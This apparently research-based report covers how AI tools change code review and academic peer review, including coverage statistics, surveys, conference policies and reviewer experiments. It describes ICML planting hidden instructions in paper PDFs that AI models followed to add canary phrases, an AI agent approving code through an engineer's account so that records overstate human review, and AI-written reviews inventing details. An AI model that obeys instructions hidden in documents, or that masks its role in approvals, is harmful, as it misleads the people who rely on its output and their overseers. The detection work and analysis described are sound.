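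Reviewers commented less almost everywhere. In pull requests reviewed by a human, inline comments per thousand changed lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026 where there was no sign of AI, and to 1.44 where there was. Much of this drop comes from longer changes. The study's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1, or about a quarter. The study also counts lines in generated files, which don't need comments in proportion to their length. Review depth probably fell by between a quarter and a half.

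The comparison with code free of AI is also weaker than it seems, because some of the changes counted as AI-free must be AI-written too. Many AI tools leave no trace, so Bodkin and colleagues treat their count of AI use, 17 percent of pull requests by the end, as a minimum.

Studies of changes that openly involved AI agents report far lower review coverage. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, counted merged pull requests that no human except their creator had reviewed or commented on. These made up 79 percent of merged pull requests that people had written with an AI agent, against 19.8 percent of those written by people alone. Among contributors who used an agent and had no earlier code in the project, the share was 87 percent, and their merged changes were accepted after about four hours on average. These newcomers received less scrutiny than established members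 who used AI, the reverse of the usual pattern, which held among people who worked without it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) similarly found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests had no recorded review and another 23 percent had reviews only from other agents. Both studies used a public dataset called AIDev and probably counted many of the same changes, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

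| Changes examined | Share with a recorded human review or comment |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues: all at one company, before and after | 89%, then 68% |
| Bodkin and colleagues: no sign of AI, early 2024 and June 2026 | about 78%, then 79% |
| Bodkin and colleagues: signs of AI, June 2026 | 71% |
| Bodkin and colleagues: bulk accounts, early 2024 and June 2026 | 49%, then 20% |
| Gao and colleagues: humans alone, merged | 80% |
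| Gao and colleagues: human with AI, merged | 21% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*: agent-authored | 16% |

Part of the gap between 71 percent and the last two rows probably comes from who counts as a reviewer. When someone asks an agent for a change, reads the result, and submits it under their own name, their reading isn't recorded as a review because they are the creator. If the agent submits the same change from its own account, that person's comment counts as an outside review. Consistent with this explanation, Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of merged pull requests from agents' own accounts had no human feedback. The tasks may also have been easier, which Gao and colleagues suggest but did not test.

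Time may account for some of the rest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review coverage was lower for agents' pull requests than for humans', but was improving while coverage for humans stayed stable. In projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of their restructuring changes and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For humans, the rates ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. Projects seem to have focused their reviews of agents' work where a mistake would matter more, as *Queue & AI* predicts an overloaded reviewer would.

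### When an agent reads first

Coverage figures don't show what human reviewers do after an AI tool has examined a change. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, traced the order of comments in 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into a period before AI reviewers, one with language models that commented on changes, and one with agents that could also search the project and run tools.

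In the last period, an agent posted a summary of the change and a human answered with one short comment in 75 to 95 percent of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents. In one case the human wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. This is recorded as a human review, although the agent had done most of the inspection.

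Decisions came faster in most projects. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that moved quickly to agents. However, dividing by length makes reviews of large changes look faster. If a 200-line change and a 400-line change both wait two days, the rate is ten days per thousand lines for the first and five for the second. Agents took part more often in reviews of large changes, so some of the improvement may be due to how the rate is calculated.

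Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they measured quality through *review smells*, warning signs in the process such as a very large change or a missing description. Reviews involving AI had more of them, mainly because one sign appears whenever the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reviews everything triggers that sign automatically. Another sign, the lack of any review, disappears if an AI reviewer takes part. Neither measure shows how many defects the reviewers caught.

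The content of the comments provides a little more evidence. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations. Agents concentrated on defects and code improvements, while humans gave broader feedback, and code authors adopted human suggestions more often. An agent that replaces a human reviewer may therefore cover a narrower range of faults. Adoption is an imperfect sign of quality, though, because code authors may also find it easier to ignore a machine.

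Outside companies like the one He and colleagues studied, fully automated loops are still uncommon. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found about 45,000 pull requests that one company's AI product had written and another's had reviewed, or 1.6 percent of the agent-authored changes it identified.

### Approvals that no one can attribute

All these counts assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) tested this assumption at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where he is technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code.

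From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine bot updates, had such an approval and had passed the required automated test. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only approval came from an AI agent that had reviewed the change and then acted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. Markers on 57 of the 71 changes showed that an agent had also helped write them. An auditor would see one engineer's work approved by another, though possibly no human had examined the code.

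The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, and at least one of them also relied on AI. That engineer's agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer then checked the findings and decided whether to approve it. The engineer reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line." Both engineers thought review had been most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the changed lines alone had added little.

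The 27 percent comes from a three-person team describing itself, so it can't show how common the practice is, but the example shows how ordinary records can overstate human review. He and colleagues filtered out known bots and standard machine-written messages, but an agent that approved silently through an engineer's account could still have been counted as human. If that happened at their company, true human coverage was below 68 percent.

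### What reviewers report

Logs cannot show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment read it carefully, but reviewers can say whether they think they are reading carefully enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, with a response rate of about 9 percent. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so this is in effect a vendor's survey.

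Thirty-five percent of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. Among people who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing, 47 percent said this now happened more often and 19 percent said less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56 percent and easier for 22 percent. These answers suggest that at least some silent approvals are shallow, and a company that sells the tools has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

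The survey asked a different group of respondents about the effects of AI reviewers. Seventy-eight percent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 4 percent said it had made it worse. But in the group asked about workload, people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty managing the volume than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use it.

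Of those who described how they responded to AI-generated review comments, 89 percent said they checked whether the comments were valid. Such checks can help catch false alarms, but they do not reveal faults the AI tool missed. The figure counts people who check comments at all, so it does not measure how often they do so or how often they verify AI-written code.

Some of the decline in comments may be harmless. Seventy-one percent of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and purpose, and some explained in interviews that AI now dealt with the small faults. But reviewers also reported being more tired and less patient, and judging a design takes more concentration than spotting a small fault.

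### How much of the extra code reaches users

When close review is scarce, an organization can keep its standard and accept that finished software will grow more slowly than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a gap of this kind among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The study matched users of AI tools with similar non-users and compared the two groups after adoption. Autocomplete raised commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. Interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140 percent, and autonomous agents to 180 percent.

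The gains shrank at each later stage. Quartz (2026) reports that developers using interactive tools wrote 741 percent more lines, submitted 65 percent more code for review, and produced 20 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For illustration, this report assumes equal weight on both in the standard formula. Doubling AI effort while human effort stays fixed then raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent. This shows why a very large increase in code can yield a small increase in software.

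The study does not isolate review from other possible bottlenecks, such as design, testing, and deciding what to build. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided a pile-up at review by letting work bypass its human reviewers. It still merged most of what its developers wrote, with the merge rate falling only from 91 to 85 percent. It is unknown whether its customers received twice as much useful software.

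### Two readings of the flat revert rate

Less human review should let more defects through unless something else catches them. He and colleagues looked for this in reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and individual developers' revert share did not rise after they started using AI.

One interpretation is that human review had been adding little. Commented reviews fell by almost half as a share of pull requests, so if those comments had been stopping many serious defects, there should have been some sign of the loss. Google's engineers value review more for keeping code understandable than for catching bugs. Evidence on AI-written code is also consistent with this interpretation. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests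 by agents with 2,275 by humans in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely. But the study compared authors rather than levels of review, and all the changes had already passed whatever check their project applied.

The flat revert rate could also mean that human review had been useful and that AI reviewers began catching the obvious bugs humans used to catch. In that case, the company restored one part of its old standard. Or the code may have had fewer defects when it reached review, which would have offset weaker checking. The revert rate would be flat in all these cases.

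The opposite reading is that reverts were the wrong measure. Teams revert a change when it fails soon and visibly. If a fault appears months later, when other code depends on the change, they are more likely to write a fix. They also do not revert a change just because it duplicates existing code or because nobody on the team understands it.

Rapid growth also makes the share of changes reverted look too low when faults take months to surface. If volume rises steadily to 3.1 times its old level over 13 months, it grows by about 9 percent a month. A revert that comes six months after the faulty change is then counted against a monthly total about 1.7 times as large as when the fault entered, which makes the share about 40 percent too low. Reverts that come within days are hardly affected, so the measure is least reliable for slow-appearing defects, which are the ones in dispute.

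One possible warning in the records is the rise in bug fixes. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The fixes could be for new defects, or developers could have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. To check, the researchers counted what the same developer did in the same repository over the week or two after a change. After AI-authored changes, developers opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. This is evidence against a burst of quick repairs, but the check would miss repairs by colleagues and defects that surfaced later.

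Newman and colleagues' survey gives some support to worries about gradual damage. Forty percent of developers said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often, while 26 percent said they saw it less often. Forty-nine percent said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said this happened less often. But respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, with 43 percent agreeing and 38 percent disagreeing.

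The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden rise in visible failures, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. It is poor evidence that human review was adding little. Bodkin and colleagues cite research from 2014, long before coding agents, that found participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. That work was also observational, but it measured defects more directly than reverts do. The company's AI reviewers may be good enough to replace the lost human attention, but nothing in these records measures what they catch. Until someone measures it, they count as a replacement for the old check.

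### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing record is a history of each defect: which pull request introduced it, when someone found it, how much harm it did, and what kind of review the change had received. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for AI companies to analyse their defects in this way. The company's issue tracker might supply part of this history, but He and colleagues did not have access to it or to data on which files each change touched.

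Even a complete history could make human review look less effective than it is. If teams send their riskiest changes to human reviewers, those changes may produce the most defects however good the reviewers are. A company could avoid this problem by randomly selecting some of its moderately risky changes to receive a human review with comments in addition to the AI review. Suppose 3 percent of changes cause a serious defect after AI review alone, and 2 percent do when a human reviews them too. A trial would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The company produced about 7,000 pull requests in an average month. If a quarter of them were moderately risky, it could enrol enough in a little over four months, though it would have to wait longer for defects that are slow to appear.

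The same trial could measure design decay and understanding. Six months or a year later, researchers could record how long developers take to modify the code in each group, how often their changes break something, and whether the author's teammates can explain the code. If the groups still matched on all of these measures, the human comments had added little to the AI review. If revert rates were similar in the first month but defect rates differed by the end of the year, there was a real loss that the flat line in the company's records did not show.

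## Peer review records: submissions, reviews and acceptance

Unlike the software company, which merged most of what its engineers wrote, leading journals and conferences reject most of what they receive, so a surge in submissions need not lower the quality of what they publish. It may only lead to more rejections, or it may make reviews less reliable. Editors keep careful counts of submissions and decisions, but hardly any measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

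### How much of the growth comes from AI

In computer science, submissions were rising quickly before AI could write a passable paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The organizers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, point out that much of their field's growth came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research.

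Reviewers were already scarce. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* that submissions to one conference, ASE, rose from 408 in 2020 to 1,136 in 2025. ASE more than doubled its reviewers, from 148 to 326, but at three reviews per paper, the average load still rose from about 8 papers per reviewer to more than 10. Newcomers make the shortage worse because they submit papers before they have enough experience to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20 percent of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Among papers that went to full review, ICLR accepted those without such an author at about half the rate of the others.

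AI's share of the growth is clearer at the management journal *Organization Science*, where a task force of editors analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (written by a human) to 100 percent (generated by AI). They also checked 230 full manuscripts and found that an abstract's score was a reasonable guide to the whole paper's score on average, but not for individual papers.

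The journal received 42 percent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the same months of the previous two years. The pandemic had increased submissions by about 20 percent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, halfway through the earlier period, so the increase over an entirely AI-free baseline could be larger.

After ChatGPT, submissions with little or no AI text fell, while AI-assisted submissions rose by more. AI may not have caused all the growth, since many people who now write with AI would have submitted a paper anyway. A comparison between business schools gives better evidence. After a ranking based on a list of journals appeared in 2005, some schools began publishing much more in those journals, which suggests that they reward publication counts. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less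 to the ranking. After ChatGPT, monthly submissions per school rose by 0.10 more at the schools that had responded strongly, and the whole difference came from papers with AI scores above 15 percent. The measure of incentives is crude, but the result suggests that AI led to additional papers, mainly where employers reward publication counts.

The pattern is similar for preprints. Gartenberg and colleagues report that, in a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, authors who adopted AI posted 36 percent more preprints than those who did not.

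Survey papers, which summarize a field's existing research, are especially easy to generate. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), Lin, Shan and colleagues used title words to find 10,063 computer-science surveys posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024. The yearly number rose throughout the period, and faster from about 2022, as did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with hardly any collaborators. In one case, at least five surveys of the same new software protocol appeared within about a month.

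### How one journal absorbed the surge

Editors at *Organization Science* can *desk-reject* a manuscript, which means rejecting it without sending it to reviewers. Since ChatGPT's release, they have done this much more often to papers with a lot of AI text.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise, share of all submissions | Invited to revise, share of reviewed papers with an outcome |
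|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% | 15% |

The last column comes from the study's counts and leaves out reviewed papers with no recorded outcome. These make up almost a third of the reviewed papers in the most heavily AI-written group, probably because those papers are the newest. So the 3.2 percent figure somewhat exaggerates how badly the most heavily AI-written papers do, but they still do worse than others even after passing the editors' first screen.

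The journal coped by recruiting more editors, and does not appear to have accepted weaker work. The number of deputy editors, who do the first screening, rose from six to eleven, and the number of senior editors from about 30 to about 60. The average load per editor stayed level or fell, although some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. All of them are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues call the arrangement unsustainable. Other journals will struggle to copy it if they recruit from the same pool.

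The editors' reasons for these rejections are less clear. The AI score predicted desk rejection even after the researchers controlled for readability and for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the native language. But when they compared papers by the same author, the score was no longer a significant predictor. It may therefore mostly identify authors whose papers do poorly anyway. Gartenberg and colleagues doubt that editors recognized the text as AI-written, but they did not test this. If some editors did recognize it and rejected papers for that reason, they had made style part of the standard for acceptance.

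Rejected papers can also burden other journals. The researchers could trace very few of them, but about 8 of the 412 rejected papers with the highest AI scores (1.9 percent) had appeared in a journal, none of them in a selective one. The rate for rejected papers with little AI text was 0.8 percent. With so few cases, the difference is only weak evidence that some journals have a lower threshold for papers with a lot of AI text.

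### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprints with more complex prose have traditionally been more likely to be published, but that when the authors had used AI, more complex prose went with a lower chance of publication. This may be because, among AI users, complexity partly reflects how much of the text the AI wrote. At *Organization Science*, abstracts with AI scores below 15 percent had average readability, while those above 70 percent were about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read.

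Papers written entirely with AI tend to have more complex prose than papers in which AI fixed only a few sentences, and the editors' decisions suggest that their content tends to be weaker. Among authors who write without AI, complex prose may still reflect command of a difficult subject. An editor who cannot tell whether an author used AI therefore learns little from a paper's style.

However, the two studies disagree about the older pattern. At *Organization Science*, submissions with more readable abstracts were desk-rejected slightly less often, by about 2 to 3 percentage points for each standard deviation in readability. That analysis combines papers from before and after ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the relationship changed. Management research may also reward plainer writing than the sciences that dominate preprint servers.

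The average abstract submitted to the journal in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations harder to read than in January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues treat this as a fall in writing quality, though their main measure, the Flesch Reading Ease score, depends only on the length of words and sentences. Nearly all of their article's reviewers questioned whether such scores measure quality. AI-heavy abstracts also contained more jargon, but they hedged less and were more specific. The figures do show that AI has not made submissions easier to read, so it has not saved reviewers time in that way.

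### Who wrote the reviews

Reviewers have the same tools as authors. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about 3.9 reviews per paper and 4.2 per reviewer. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, which draws on an article in *Nature*, reports that reviewers had two weeks to review five papers. In a 2021 survey that Parra and colleagues cite, 88 percent of software engineering reviewers spent more than two hours on a single journal paper. At that rate, five papers would take more than ten hours of unpaid work.

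ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could examine them. In November 2025 the company that makes Pangram screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Authors relied on AI less than reviewers did, with 9 percent of papers having more than half their text classed as AI-generated. ICLR had already removed some fully AI-written papers, so the 9 percent figure is a little low.

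False alarms are unlikely to explain the 21 percent, though the company sells the detector. It ran the same software on more than 10,000 ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the software classed none of them as fully AI-generated. That result would be very unlikely if the false alarm rate were above 3 in 10,000, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would account for only about 23 of the 15,899 flagged reviews. In an independent test cited by Gartenberg and colleagues, economists found that an earlier version wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human texts and missed between about 0.5 and 4 percent of AI ones.

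This check cannot show whether the detector can tell reviews composed by AI from reviews drafted by a person and rewritten by AI, because neither kind existed in 2022. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for help with language if they disclosed it. The 21 percent figure is therefore strong evidence about who worded the reviews but weaker evidence about who judged the papers.

If none of those reviews involved human judgement, the average paper had about 3.1 human reviews instead of 3.9. If they were distributed randomly, about 60 percent of papers received at least one. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate, made with a different method, that between 6.5 and 17 percent of reviews at conferences in 2023 and 2024 contained AI-generated text. AI use has also spread among journal reviewers. At *Organization Science*, more than 30 percent of recent reviews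 had some AI text, and the group scoring between 30 and 70 percent grew fastest.

Compulsory reviewing may partly explain the use of AI in reviews. In Hakobyan's model, reviewers with little time can decline or submit a machine-written report. Many conferences now require authors to review in exchange for submitting, which makes it hard for them to decline. AI use was much higher in reviews than in papers, and Plagiarism Today suggests this is because people write papers by choice and on their own schedule, whereas reviews are an obligation with a short deadline.

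### Whether AI-written reviews change scores and decisions

Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR gave an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi argues that reviewers must have let AI judge the papers, because the scores would have been equal if they had used it only to express their own opinions. But the gap could also arise because lenient or inexperienced reviewers are more likely to use AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper would rule out differences between papers, and comparing the same person's reviews with and without AI would help control for differences between reviewers.

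Even if AI caused the whole difference, replacing one human review in four would raise a paper's average score by less than 0.1. This could affect only borderline papers, and it would benefit those that happened to get such a reviewer. Decisions would become a little more arbitrary, but acceptances would not increase greatly.

Journal decisions show no clear effect either. Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether the average AI score of a paper's reviews predicted rejection, using papers at *Organization Science* that reached reviewers. Moving from wholly human to wholly AI-written reviews was associated with a rejection rate about 5 percentage points higher, but the margin of error runs from about 8 points lower to 17 points higher, so the data do not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring the AI-written reviews and relying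 on their own judgement or the human reviewers. If so, the journal has maintained its threshold by having editors do work that reviewers used to do.

### Which part of the standard moved

Acceptance rates show no sign that the threshold has fallen, but they're a poor guide to it because the same threshold gives different rates depending on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026, or 27 percent of its valid submissions. Excluding the 5,042 papers that authors withdrew before a decision and the 779 that the conference desk-rejected, it accepted 39 percent.

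ICLR compared its 2026 decisions with reviewers' opinions and found a pattern similar to earlier years. This is reassuring only if a given score still means what it used to. A security breach also disrupted the process. Someone published the names of authors and reviewers during the discussion period. After reports of threats and collusion, the chairs reset the scores, froze the discussions and assigned new area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of a group of papers). The new area chairs had to estimate how each discussion would have ended. ICLR 2026 is therefore a poor test of how volume alone affects decisions.

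Reviewing has changed more visibly. Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed 14 area chairs and program chairs of AI and human–computer interaction conferences between September and November 2025. All of them said peer review was overstretched long before generative AI. One said that committee members were being assigned 8 to 15 reviews for a single conference. Another, a postdoctoral researcher, said that first-year doctoral students used to review under guidance, but that numbers had made such quality control impossible. Heavier workloads and less supervision would lower the effective standard of review even if nobody used AI.

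Interviewees also described new work for the people who oversee reviews. One senior reviewer now has to check that reviews are not AI-generated, as well as thorough and polite. This is difficult because AI-generated reviews are usually polite. Another interviewee had used AI-drafted summaries of reviewers' discussions at AAAI, another large AI conference, and complained that there was no way to tell the system to ignore a terrible review.

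Thirteen of the 14 chairs interviewed accepted AI for tasks such as improving grammar or organizing a review but wanted humans to judge a paper's novelty and merit. The sample is small, and people with strong views were probably more likely to take part. The interviews also covered sensitive conduct, so they are better evidence of what chairs consider proper than of how often reviewers delegate their judgement.

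Review depth has become harder to measure because length no longer reflects effort. Emi found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR were longer than human ones. At *Organization Science*, where reviews average about 1,120 words, a review's AI score was not significantly related to its length after the researchers controlled for the reviewer and the manuscript.

The same comparison provides the best evidence of a change in what reviewers examine. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words associated with five topics: theory, contribution, clarity, data and statistical methods. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and reviews by the same person, which removes fixed differences between papers and between reviewers. Reviews with more AI text emphasized theory more and data less, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Word counts are a rough measure, since a reviewer can identify a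 serious flaw in the data in one sentence. But if the shift reflects less examination of the data, it would matter for papers whose prose is more convincing than their evidence. Whether AI reviews find real faults is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Fabricated references

ICLR found many references to nonexistent papers in its 2026 submissions. This is one of the few errors that anyone can confirm. ICLR used software to extract every reference and look it up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the conference's chairs then checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal.

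For fabricated references, the process comes close to restoring or even raising the old standard. Few human reviewers would look up every reference in five papers, whereas the software could check them all, and named officials remained responsible for the outcome. But ICLR did not publish how many of its 779 desk rejections were for fabricated references, or how many fabrications reviewers had noticed unaided, so we can't say how much ordinary review was missing. The check would also miss a real reference that does not support the paper's claim.

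AI-written reviews can contain made-up details too. One chair interviewed by Chakravorti and colleagues had received a review that recommended rejecting a paper about families and described it as a study of children with ADHD, though the paper never mentioned ADHD. The chair suspected AI but could not prove it. No conference has a routine check for this kind of error comparable to the one for references.

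### Rules that limit submissions

Several institutions have changed their written rules since late 2025. Some changes restrict what authors can submit, and others determine how reviewers may use AI.

| Venue | Limits on submissions | AI help for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, from October 2025 | Computer-science surveys must already have passed peer review | Not applicable |
| ICLR 2026 | Desk rejection for heavy, undisclosed AI use | Allowed if disclosed |
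| ICLR 2027 | Caps on papers per author | Limited help allowed, with disclosure and original notes |
| ICML 2026 | Papers must nominate a qualified reviewer | Banned for some reviewers, limited for others |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Desk rejection for excessive AI text | Not listed here |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No cap | Only with AI systems that the conference has approved |

ICLR's rules for 2027 reduce the number of papers that reach its reviewers. An author may appear on at most 20 papers, and at most one of those may lack an author who is qualified to review, meaning someone who has published at a major machine-learning venue. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR removes the excess papers at random.

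The first cap affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded it in 2026. The second would have had more effect. About 40 percent of the papers with no author on the reviewing committee had an author who submitted several such papers. Those papers made up about 8 percent of all submissions, but the cap would have removed fewer because each author could have kept one. ICLR expected many more papers of this kind for 2027.

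Lawford argues that quotas will lead authors to send their best work, but this applies only when authors choose which papers to submit, not when the conference removes papers at random. The newcomer cap also gives people a reason to list as a co-author a qualified researcher who did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges this and has asked people to report offers of such co-authorship.

ICLR also requires more reviewing. If a paper has a qualified author, at least one author must review three or more papers, and an author with three or more papers must review at least six. The minimum of three is below the 3.9 reviews that the average paper received in 2026, and one author can cover two papers with the same three reviews. The conference therefore still depends on people who review more than they are required to.

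The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, took a more drastic approach in 2026. After checking its detection model for false alarms, NeurIPS decided to desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4 percent) for breaking its limits on AI use. It asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. Under this rule, papers must meet a condition on how they were written as well as the existing conditions on quality. This saves reviewers' time, but it could exclude a sound paper written by AI and let through a poor one written by a person.

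### Rules on AI in reviewing, and how conferences enforce them

ICML, the third of the large machine-learning conferences, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned large language models entirely. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text. According to leimao, in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, reviewers under Policy B could not ask a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses or ask it for an outline. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, but ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required those who were also reviewers to accept the same ban when reviewing.

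To enforce the ban, ICML hid instructions in every PDF for any AI model reading the file to use two specific phrases in its review. The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and chose two at random for each paper. The chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained the right pair had almost certainly come from a model. In tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80 percent of the time. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was just reporting the hidden text.

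Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 people broke Policy A's ban on AI in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews at ICML. Of these people, 398 had papers of their own that depended on their reviewing, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. Every offender had agreed not to use AI, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had been assigned to Policy A.

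ICML's 1 percent is much lower than ICLR's 21 percent, but the two figures measure different things. ICML counted only reviewers under the ban, and its method caught only those who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. Word of the hidden text also spread early in the review period, so careful offenders could avoid it. The true rate of violations was probably higher, and ICML did not claim otherwise.

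Enforcement also wasted some of the reviewing it was meant to protect. ICML deleted the offending reviews, which left some area chairs looking for replacements, and it rejected some papers that already had a full set of reviews. These rejections punished reviewers, regardless of the papers' merits.

ICLR has been more lenient with reviews. In 2026 it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated, but left the chairs to judge its quality. For 2027, reviewers may use AI to a limited extent but must submit their original notes and everything they typed into the model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* treats a large mismatch between the notes and the final review as misrepresentation. If reviewers comply, the notes will show whether they formed a judgement before AI supplied the wording, which no detector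 can show. A reviewer could still generate the notes with AI, although the policy forbids it.

Clearer rules may help the people who apply them. Nine of the 14 chairs interviewed by Chakravorti and colleagues complained of vague AI policies, and one said that without an agreed standard it was hard to justify intervening even when a review looked machine-written. Conferences are also trying to discourage careless work. In a 2026 pilot described in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, area chairs who had submitted papers could not see the reviews of their own work until they had finished their duties.

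Two conferences have set up randomized comparisons that could show how AI help affects reviews. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to one of its two policies, partly to measure differences in outcomes, according to its *LLM Policy*. In a 2026 NeurIPS experiment, volunteer reviewers are randomly assigned, for each review, to use no AI, a chatbot with little guidance, or a chatbot with structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how they were produced. NeurIPS has announced the design but no results. The ratings will measure how useful the reviews appear to experienced readers. Planted errors of the kind Naito proposes would also show how many faults reviewers catch in each condition.

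## Experiments on AI reviewers and on people who use them

Experiments can give a better estimate than conference records of how many faults reviewers catch, because researchers can choose who or what reviews the work and sometimes know its faults in advance. Some experiments test the AI reviewer alone, and others test people who read its output before reaching their own verdict.

### How scientists rated AI and human criticisms

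The most detailed comparison is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, from May 2026. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents read the same versions of the manuscripts as the human reviewers. They could open the authors' code and search the web, and could make at most five criticisms of each paper.

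The scientists, who worked in the same subfields as the papers, first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and the weakest human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
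|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

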